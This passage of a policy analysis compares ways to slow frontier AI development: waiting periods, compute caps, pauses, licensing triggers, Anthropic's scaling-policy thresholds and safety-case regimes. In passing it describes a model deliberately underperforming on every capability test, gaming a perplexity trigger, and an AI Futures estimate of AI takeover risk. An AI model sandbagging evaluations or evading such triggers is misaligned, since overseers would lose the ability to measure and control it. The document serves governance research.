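Growth eventually settles into an exponential with a lower rate s. Substituting A = e^(st) gives s·e^(st) = k·e^(s(t − τ)), and dividing by e^(st) leaves s = k·e^(−sτ). The faster capability grows, the further the permitted model falls behind during the wait, and the more the wait slows growth.

The table uses τ = 0.2, a wait of 73 days, which is in the middle of Amodei's range.

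| Rate without a wait (k) | Rate with a wait (s) | Slower by | Years to a 100-fold gain, without a wait | Years to a 100-fold gain, with a wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 9% | 9.21 | 10.09 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 26% | 2.30 | 3.10 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 57% | 0.46 | 1.08 |

A waiting period slows a fast AI automation loop by a larger percentage than a slow one. This supports Amodei's description of the wait, quoted by Gould and Bostock, as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". A regulator can therefore set the wait without knowing how fast the loop will run.

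The wait, however, adds less time to the fastest loop in the table (0.62 years) than to the slowest (0.88 years), because a fast loop makes the same progress in so little time. For the fastest loop, the wait more than doubles the time people have to notice a problem and respond, but they still have only 13 months in all.

The equation also assumes that all growth comes from AI. Suppose that half of the growth at k = 2 comes from sources the wait doesn't affect, such as human researchers and additional chips. The equation becomes dA/dt = A(t) + A(t − τ), and s falls from 2 to 1.71. The wait then slows growth by about 14% instead of 26%. The disagreement between METR and Tadepalli about what caused Anthropic's speed-up therefore matters for policy, because a waiting period slows growth less when AI contributes less to research.

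### How far the results depend on the model

Some models of AI progress contain no such loop. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) tracks AI's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI can complete. It assumes that better algorithms come from experimental compute and that AI researchers play no part. Under this assumption, if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon grows half as fast. The paper acknowledges that the assumption is contestable and that it rules out a runaway improvement in software alone.

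A waiting period would have no effect in that model, because nobody uses AI to do the research. A cap on the share of compute used for research would still eventually delay progress by a fixed amount of time, as in the calculation for the November plan. A regulator who doubts that AI will speed up AI research therefore has more reason to choose a cap. But the AI Futures Project notes that people who don't expect rapid self-improvement might not oppose a waiting period, because they would expect to lose little by it.

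Changing one assumption about the loop can shift a forecast far more than a waiting period does. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapted the AI Futures model so that AI improves more slowly at judging which results will matter in real use, a skill that is hard to train because it is hard to measure. The skill improves by 0.5 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, instead of 3 in the original model. In the adapted model, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. That 20-month difference is at least four times the delay Lifland expects from a wait of 60 to 90 days. None of these models has a track record of predicting how companies respond to such a rule, since Anthropic only began its own trial at the end of November.

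The AI Futures Project's forecasters have changed their emphasis while comparing the two approaches. In August they noted that caps on research compute slow progress mostly at lower levels of capability, while waiting periods slow it more at higher levels, where they think extra time is worth most. By 24 November, elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judged caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They like caps for slowing progress immediately and waiting periods for their longer-term benefits. They would use both if politics allowed, and otherwise push for whichever is clearly more feasible. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger prefers to block companies from using new models internally, mostly as part of a system that grants permission based on a risk assessment.

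## Pauses and moratoria

A moratorium stops a whole class of activity, either for a fixed time or until some condition holds, whereas waiting periods and caps on research compute slow development but let it continue. Its drafters have to decide what it bans, whom it binds, how inspectors would detect a breach and what would end it.

### Fixed terms and conditions

The best-known pause proposal is an open letter published in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology. Its signers called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. The letter gave no method for checking who had stopped, and no leading developer paused.

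Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reviews a later debate among people who worry about advanced AI. None of them would defend a simple six-month pause, although many had signed the letter. Most expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so such a short pause might not block anything the companies had planned.

The Future of Life Institute's next statement, in October 2025, replaced the date with conditions. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety. A condition avoids an arbitrary date, but somebody has to judge when it is met, and the statement doesn't specify who. The policy analyst Dean Ball and others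 objected that it gave no details of how a moratorium would work. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details.

A US bill now contains some of those details. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Its official summary, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists these terms:

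- Nobody may develop or deploy a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The ban also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.
- Work on advanced AI stops until a new cabinet-level agency is running and has clear rules for reviewing models.
- The agency monitors frontier systems for dangerous capabilities and supervises the destruction of any superintelligence.
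- People who try to get around the ban or the pause face up to 20 years in prison, and companies face a "corporate death penalty".

The pause would apply to "advanced" systems, meaning those trained on at least 10^25 FLOP (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). On Denain and Wu's assumptions, a training run of that size would take about 10,000 chips five to eleven weeks, so the pause would cover many models well behind the frontier. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the agency to build or sell such systems.

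The bill comes closest to a moratorium on autonomous AI development in its list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include a system's ability to modify its own functions, deceive humans or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with these characteristics, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the agency to watch for. Under Roll Call's description, the ban could cover models already on the market if it applied to every system able to deceive people.

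The pause would end only when the agency was fully staffed and had set its rules. Congress could therefore prolong the pause by refusing to fund the agency, without voting to extend it, and a president who disliked the pause could rush out weak rules to end it sooner.

An earlier bill, which Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026, would stop construction instead of training. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), nobody could build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. The definition covers facilities for developing or running models at scale, and those that draw more than 20 megawatts and use high-performance server racks or liquid cooling. Breaches would be easy to see because building sites are hard to hide, but developers could keep training models in their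 existing data centres. Calero adds that such a moratorium restricts customers' use as much as research, and affects specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

### A draft agreement to halt training

The most complete design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would:

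1. ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP;
2. approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller ones alone;
3. find existing AI chips, track new ones and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities;
4. ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

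On Denain and Wu's assumptions, 16 chips, the largest cluster that can legally go unmonitored, would take three to seven weeks to complete a run of 10^22 FLOP and six to thirteen years to complete one of 10^24. Someone cheating with such a cluster therefore couldn't get near the banned range in any useful time.

The ban that Scher and colleagues propose starts below the scale of some existing models. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using both, but nobody could train a new model of that size. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities, and because they think a limit that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low.

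The ban on research is the most controversial part of the proposal, and the people proposing it say they are "not excited" about it. Without the ban, if algorithms kept improving about threefold a year, the coalition would have to shrink the largest cluster allowed without monitoring at the same rate to keep the same assurance. A limit of 16 chips would fall below one chip within three years. Large improvements can also arrive with little warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for the same performance about sevenfold on its own.

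Governments could not detect this kind of research by monitoring chips, so they would rely on intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. It would still give governments a great deal of power over scientists, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state could abuse it.

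The halt that Scher and colleagues propose might last decades. The conditions for lifting it could include a record of several years of solving AI alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. They accept that governments lack the political will for this today, so they propose reaching the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building.

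### The overhang

The most common objection to a pause is that while training is stopped, chips keep improving, companies keep buying them and researchers keep finding better methods. When the pause ends, developers can use all of this at once. Astral Codex Ten describes the result as one giant jump in place of gradual progress, which is worse for safety because researchers lose the chance to find and fix problems in simpler systems first.

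Suppose the compute available to developers for their largest training runs grows fourfold a year, regardless of legal limits. The overhang is the ratio of this available compute to the compute the law permits.

| Policy | Permitted compute (today = 1) | Potential compute | Overhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | 1 | 2 | 2-fold |
| Three-year pause | 1 | 64 | 64-fold |
| Three years under a cap that doubles yearly | 8 | 64 | 8-fold |

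A gradual cap therefore also builds an overhang, but more slowly. Three years under the doubling cap create the same gap as an 18-month pause.

Calero uses overhangs to argue against short, early pauses. After an early pause, developers reach the critical window, when safety work is most productive, later but pass through it just as fast. A slowdown that lasts through the window gives people more time to work inside it.

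To illustrate the size of the effect, we can use compute as a proxy for capability and assume that the window runs from 16 to 64 times today's compute.

| Policy | Enters window | Leaves window | Time inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Year 2 | Year 3 | 12 months |
| Six-month pause now, no catching up | Year 2.5 | Year 3.5 | 12 months |
| Six-month pause now, overhang closes at once | Year 2 | Year 3 | 12 months |
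| Six-month pause from year 1.5, then eightfold growth until developers catch up | Year 2.3 | Year 3 | 8 months |
| Cap that doubles yearly, kept throughout | Year 4 | Year 6 | 24 months |

Calero worries most about the case in the fourth row, where the pause ends just before the window. Developers then rush through the window while they catch up, and society has four fewer months to prepare than it would have had without a pause.

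The doubling cap does well only because it stays in place. If the government lifted it after three years and developers caught up at once, they would jump from 8 to 64 times today's compute and skip the window. Ending a three-year pause would have the same effect. In practice, developers would need time to build larger clusters and get huge training runs to work, so the jump would take months or years.

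A pause inside the window can work as well as a cap. If developers stopped for a year at 32 times today's compute and then resumed at the old pace, they would also spend 24 months in the window. Calero thinks the best policy might be to slow down on the way in, stop for a while and then let capabilities rise slowly. That requires knowing where the window is. Staying in the window also gives thieves longer to steal a powerful model, so the extra time is worth having only if people use it to prepare.

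### Whether progress has to snap back

One reply to the overhang objection is that demand drives progress in hardware. Chipmakers improve through practice and large production runs, which depend on sales. Calero expects a six-month pause to make no difference to hardware, but thinks that five years of limits on research compute could slow it noticeably. If potential compute grew threefold a year instead of fourfold, the overhang after a three-year pause would be 27-fold instead of 64-fold, and under the doubling cap it would be 3.4-fold instead of 8-fold. The effect could be smaller because customers would keep buying computing power to run existing models. Calero doesn't claim much confidence about any of this.

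Another reply is that the pause doesn't have to end while the danger remains. If a government holds the limit until researchers know how to build advanced AI safely, a jump in capabilities afterwards would do much less harm. The government could also wait until progress runs into physical limits and the overhang stops growing.

The limit is hard to hold for that long. As the overhang grows, reaching the forbidden level gets cheaper, more groups can afford it, and each of them gains more by breaking the rule. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines the end point, when people can train a dangerous model on a laptop and governments have to restrict ordinary computers or give up. He thought a total stop might gain a few decades. When he sharply limited the computing resources assumed in an online forecasting model, its predicted date for transformative AI moved from 2040 to 2070 at the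 latest.

A government could also release the overhang slowly. If it allowed compute to grow eightfold a year after a three-year pause, developers would need six years to close the 64-fold gap. Nora Belrose, a critic of pauses whom Alexander quotes, doubts that governments would be that patient once countries outside the pause began to catch up.

### How two real moratoria ended

The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 shows how abruptly a moratorium can end. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped their tests that November while they negotiated a treaty. They had not agreed on a system of inspection, and France, which had not joined them, exploded its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. By the end of October the Soviet Union had set off the largest bomb in history. The nuclear powers carried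 out 178 tests in 1962, more than in any other year.

An overhang probably contributed to that surge, since weapons laboratories had kept designing bombs that they couldn't test. The crises of the Cold War also contributed a lot. A year later the three countries signed a treaty that banned all but underground tests. In the debate that Alexander reviewed, Matthew Barnett cited the ban on above-ground tests as a temporary moratorium that became permanent, and worried that an AI pause might also become permanent. The history supports both fears, because the informal moratorium collapsed and the treaty that replaced it still holds.

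Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. In 2012, influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on this work that ended up lasting a year. In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. This halted about 20 projects, though the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, later exempted about half of them. The funding pause ended with little publicity.

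In 2014 the US government paused federal funding for some gain-of-function research until it had a new policy, rather than until a set date. The policy took three years. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, and a federal panel began reviewing the riskiest proposals one by one. The panel soon approved two influenza projects much like those that had started the dispute, and no burst of research followed. But the review didn't settle the dispute. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy.

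AI probably resembles nuclear testing more closely than virus research. Virologists had no equivalent of chips that improve every year, and few of them were in a race worth billions of dollars. The virus pause also applied only to federal grants, so other funders could continue. An AI moratorium that only withheld public money would hardly affect companies that pay for their own research.

### The case for stopping

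Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. Häggström argues that slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h would not remove the danger, so the driver has to stop. He first used those speeds to represent Amodei's proposal, but changed the 50 to 85 after reading Amodei's November essay. Anthropic's 14-day wait, applied to six generations of models, would total 84 days.

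Slowing AI development helps only if people detect danger in time to avoid it. If evaluators needed three months to find a new dangerous capability, developers would be using 41% more compute by the time they heard about it at fourfold annual growth, and 19% more under the doubling cap. A pause brings this overshoot to zero, but it also leaves evaluators with no new models to examine. Calero therefore thinks that stopping too early would not help people learn where the danger begins. Scher and colleagues instead want to stop well short of dangerous capabilities, because nobody can reliably predict when they will appear.

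A halt on large training runs is also clearer than a cap on research compute, because any large run is a breach, while compliance with a cap depends on how auditors classify each job. The MIRI draft is somewhat less simple, because its inspectors must still tell training from inference and check that approved runs use only approved methods.

Timing affects verification too. Scher and colleagues argue that once someone has trained a model that is dangerous merely to run, governments have to control inference as well as training, which requires more invasive inspections. The same applies to models that can automate AI research, since they could find better algorithms that make up for limits on hardware.

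Lifland wants an immediate pause partly to gain time and partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating an international slowdown. Lifland would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then "as slowly as possible without losing to China". Lifland thinks domestic action alone wouldn't be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years and the US lead is much shorter than that.

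Lifland quotes Amodei's three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the technology has great benefits, and it can be built safely. The first reason is strongest against a country pausing alone. It is much weaker against an agreement that binds China and that both sides can verify, though nobody has shown that such an agreement is achievable. Any slowdown loses some of the technology's benefits, and a longer one loses more.

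The remaining disagreement is about how hard it is to make AI safe. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe development was impossible. Lifland doesn't think researchers, even with AI's help, are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

Calero, who generally prefers gradual limits, lists four conditions in which a pause could still be the right choice:

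- harm jumps sharply as capabilities rise;
- safety work doesn't become much more productive as danger approaches;
- no good early signs show where the danger lies;
- preparation takes so long that only a complete stop provides enough time.

Häggström's fog is the case with no early signs, so the two differ mainly over how much tests can reveal. Lifland's view that safety needs many years fits the last condition. In the worked example, developers cross the window while compute grows fourfold. If preparation took ten years, a cap that kept them in the window that long could rise by only about 15% a year, which in practice would be very close to a pause.

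## Licensing tiers and capability triggers

A pause applies whether or not anyone has found a danger. A capability trigger restricts developers only once a test or other evidence shows that a model has reached an agreed level. This causes little disruption if the danger is far away, but it protects people only if somebody notices the danger in time and acts on it.

### Staircases and single steps

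A licence is permission that a developer needs before it trains or releases a model. A tiered licence sets stricter conditions for more capable models. Suppose a regulator scores models from 0 to 100, with tiers starting at 50, 70 and 90, and requires a month of testing before release for every tier a model has reached. A model that scores 71 then needs one more month of testing than a model that scores 69. If the regulator merges the tiers into a single trigger at 70 that requires three months of testing, the difference grows to three months. Errors in the score also matter more, since mistaking a 69 for a 71 now delays a model's release by three months instead of one.

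The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was published in 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, it defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The pause would have lasted only until the safeguards were in place, so a company that prepared early would never have had to stop.

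### From evidence to restriction

A trigger needs an indicator, a way to measure it, someone to decide, a restriction and a condition for lifting that restriction. A recent proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, shows how much detail each of these requires. He suggested that developers agree not to cross "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) examines a simple version of the idea.

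1. **Indicator.** Perplexity falls as pre-training improves, but it doesn't show what a model can do, and it misses gains from post-training. Larsen and colleagues think that today's pre-trained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. In that case the danger could arrive without setting off the trigger.
2. **Measurement.** Larsen and colleagues expect that a third party could easily build a shared set of test texts. But a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to any text with a Z in it, and it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would have to read the training code and data to catch subtler versions of this trick.
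3. **Decision.** Pachocki's post doesn't say who would judge whether a company had crossed the limit.
4. **Restriction.** Companies would stop training models with lower perplexity. They could go on looking for better algorithms, which would pile up unused and create an overhang.
5. **Release.** The limit would hold until monitoring "achieves a certain concrete milestone", which Pachocki leaves open. Companies under commercial pressure have good reason to choose an easy one.

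Larsen and colleagues prefer other ways of slowing down, but they still support the proposal, mainly because it would create a first common standard that companies could then improve.

### Thresholds already in law

The thresholds in existing laws mostly avoid these difficulties by using compute and revenue, which a company knows in advance. The table covers the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on it, California's SB 53 as signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

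| Law | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | About 10^23 FLOP | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Also notify the Commission, test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers |
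| California SB 53, large developers | 10^26 FLOP and more than $500 million in annual revenue | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of risk assessments of internal use |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 FLOP and more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours |

The EU uses 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a guideline for deciding which models count as general-purpose. It presumes that models above 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk, but developers can try to rebut this, and the Commission can also designate smaller models as systemic risks. Compute is a first filter, and officials can then look at the model itself.

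None of these laws limits the size or number of training runs. The duties take some of a frontier developer's staff time and require it to disclose things it might prefer to keep private, but it can meet them without delaying a run. The bill that New York's legislature first passed contained a stronger provision, a ban on deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed it. The EU's law allows the Commission to demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but that power covers models on the EU market, not training.

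The set of developers that a fixed threshold covers also changes over time. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a developer that trains with 10^25 FLOP today will pass California's 10^26 FLOP threshold in about 20 months, so the law will cover companies further and further behind the frontier. Better algorithms have the opposite effect. If the compute needed for a given result keeps falling 2.8-fold a year, a developer will be able to match today's 10^26 FLOP models with 10^25 FLOP in a little over two years and stay exempt.

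### The power to block a model

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, argues that transparency is no longer enough. Anthropic wants US officials to have the legal power to stop or penalise the release of a model that could well cause a catastrophe. Civil penalties would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. The rules would cover models trained on more than 10^25 FLOP by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. The spending criterion would cover a well-funded laboratory that has hardly any customers.

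A power to block deployment does little to slow development if the company can still use the blocked model for its own research. The company loses sales, but its next model isn't delayed. Amodei's November outline would extend the power to "internal frontier training/deployments" that present an unacceptable risk to the public. Companies would have to assess the risks, including the risk of theft, each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and a defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary decisions. Such a block would work like an open-ended waiting period for a company that wants to use its new model in research.

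Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws, and would keep companies liable for harm even if they had complied with the federal rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but doubts that liability alone would give companies the right incentives.

Lifland supports the blocking power but has low expectations for it. Given the current state of risk assessment, Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable, but prefers them to trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against benefits to themselves.

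In the summer of 2026, the US government held back three models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, without a law written for the purpose. Each restriction changed who could use a finished model and when. These restrictions show that the government can act quickly against a particular model. But no US law had specified a test result at which such a restriction would start or end, so other companies couldn't learn from them how to avoid the same treatment. The restrictions were not triggers in the strict sense, because nobody had agreed on them in advance.

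### What companies did as their thresholds came close

Anthropic's safety policy is a better test of triggers because Anthropic wrote down the threshold and the consequences in advance. One threshold concerned models that could automate AI research. Under the policy in force at the start of 2026, crossing it would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them.

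On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Semafor reported that the old version had a "binary trigger", which required Anthropic to stop training unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe, and that the new version allowed more flexible responses.

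In the latest version of its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it will follow the recommendations only if it is confident that competitors are doing the same. It can still pause if it thinks a pause is appropriate.

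Anthropic's rewrite of its policy could be a sensible correction or a sign that a company won't keep a burdensome promise when it has to act on it. The timing fits both explanations. Anthropic had published nine versions of the policy in under three years, several of which clarified or moved thresholds, so the threshold was never as fixed as a legal one. Either way, a government can't count on a voluntary trigger to slow a company whose rivals keep going.

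### Anthropic's research threshold in November

Version 3.4 also defines the research threshold precisely. Anthropic meets it by building models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also meets it through a "dramatic acceleration", which means that Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, with automated research plausibly explaining a substantial part of the increase. Suppose that in a normal year compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold total gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity is a much weaker condition, because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments.

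Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than twofold. METR read a private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that they hadn't.

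METR also studied the pace in October, with access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Its main analysis, based on a composite of many benchmarks, put progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the team settled on "about twice", but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), concluded that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

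Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

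Zinner also defends the use of expectations. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind it is over, so a trigger based on scores will come too late. In the same series of filings, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't specify which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

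Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to slow down. The policy calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development that AI systems search for threats, systematic tests of Claude's alignment, and risk reports with outside review. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Later that month it postponed its next pre-training run, though these plans did not require it to.

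If the threshold was crossed by 15 July, the formal decision came 118 days later. At fourfold annual growth, developers' compute would have risen by 57% in the meantime. A restriction that took effect at the decision would have been 118 days late.

### False alarms and misses

Errors can come from noisy measurements as well as from delay. A noisy measurement can lead a regulator to restrict a safe model (a false alarm) or allow a dangerous one (a miss). The regulator can reduce misses by setting the trigger below the level it thinks dangerous, but this safety margin causes more false alarms.

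Suppose models become dangerous at a true score of 100, and a test gives the true score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The table compares a safe model with a true score of 90 and a dangerous model with a true score of 100.

| Trigger set at | Safety margin | Safe model stopped | Dangerous model missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 2% | 50% |
| 95 | 5 points | 16% | 16% |
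| 90 | 10 points | 50% | 2% |

The best margin depends on how common dangerous models are and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose one model in ten is at 100, the rest are at 90, and a miss does 100 times as much harm. The regulator should lower the trigger until a further cut would cause as much harm through extra false alarms as it would prevent by avoiding misses. For bell-shaped errors, that point is

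T = 95 + 2.5 × ln(0.9 / (0.1 × 100)) ≈ 89

where 95 is midway between the two models and 2.5 is the variance of the error (25) divided by the gap between them (10). A trigger at 89 misses only 1.4% of the dangerous models, but it stops 58% of the safe ones. If misses are catastrophic and tests are poor, the best trigger therefore comes close to a permanent restriction.

Better tests help much more than a better margin. If the standard deviation falls to 2.5, the best trigger moves up to 93.5, where it stops 8% of the safe models and misses 0.5% of the dangerous ones. Total expected harm from errors falls by more than 80%. Averaging four tests would achieve this only if their errors were independent, and a model that deliberately underperforms may do so on all four.

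Tests can also become too easy for the models they measure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, with models scoring too close to the maximum to be told apart. Repeating the same tests doesn't help at that point. The summary also notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap, overlooked for eleven months, in the classifiers that filter dangerous requests. Even a trigger that works perfectly can fail to protect anyone if the safeguards it requires have undiscovered gaps.

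The safety margin has to cover growth between tests as well as noise in the results. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in scale, so that a model that passed its tests would still be well short of dangerous capabilities. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold, that buffer lasts about nine months. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer and that its methods couldn't predict it with confidence, so it relied on rough estimates instead.

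An earlier warning level for the research threshold would have been simple to set. A trigger at 1.5 times the normal rate instead of 2 would have gone off no later than August, since the private report's figures implied 1.97. It might have been a false alarm, because the low end of METR's range was 1.1. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy mentions that earlier and more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible. It might be better to restore some intermediate steps. A false alarm at a low step does little harm, so regulators can place it well short of the danger.

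### Requiring proof of safety

Under an ordinary trigger, development continues unless somebody finds evidence of danger. Under a safety-case rule, a developer may not proceed until an assessor accepts a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. When the evidence is unclear, a trigger tends to let dangerous development continue, while a safety-case rule tends to stop safe development if the assessors are strict.

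In August 2026 the AI Futures Project called a version of this its best guess at the ideal regime. Several third-party assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the catastrophic risk each company would create over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates and require companies to stay below a limit, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

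The 1% comes from an illustration in which the group supposed that AI, at full speed, would take 18 months to go from automating all coding to surpassing top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The group assumed that regulation could cut that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies that each run a 1% risk every month reach a combined risk of 40% after about 17 months, since 1 − 0.99^51 ≈ 0.40. The group acknowledged that this is high. US aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, and a 1% monthly risk is about 14,000 times as high per hour.

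The case for limiting risk directly is that pace is only a proxy for it. A limit on compute treats careful and reckless companies alike. Under a limit on risk, a company can advance further if it uses safer but less efficient algorithms or monitors its models more closely, and it has a reason to withdraw a model that tries to pass its own goals on to its successor. Unlike a constant share of research compute, a limit on risk would also constrain companies most in the late stages of development.

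The group also listed serious weaknesses. Companies would press the assessors to find their models safe. A government could use subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. Assessors who look only a month or so ahead would not reward long-term safety research and might overlook the harm from model theft. The group therefore suggested starting with simpler limits and moving to risk assessments after more preparation.

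By 30 November, one of its contributors was arguing that this preparation was nowhere near complete. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, starts with an imaginary box that always answers correctly whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. Even with such a box, Westover thinks that blocking only dangerous deployments would be a mistake:

- Thieves could take a company's algorithms, or a model too dangerous to deploy, and use them anyway.
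- A promise to stop later is hard to believe. A company that slows down now pays a real cost, which gives rivals and other countries a better reason to join in.
- Companies would have a reason to avoid releasing models or running tests in which the models might misbehave, so the public would know less about what AI can do.

Westover's more damaging objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would therefore rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to approve, and companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Westover also sees a risk that assessors might instead hold back development for so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first.

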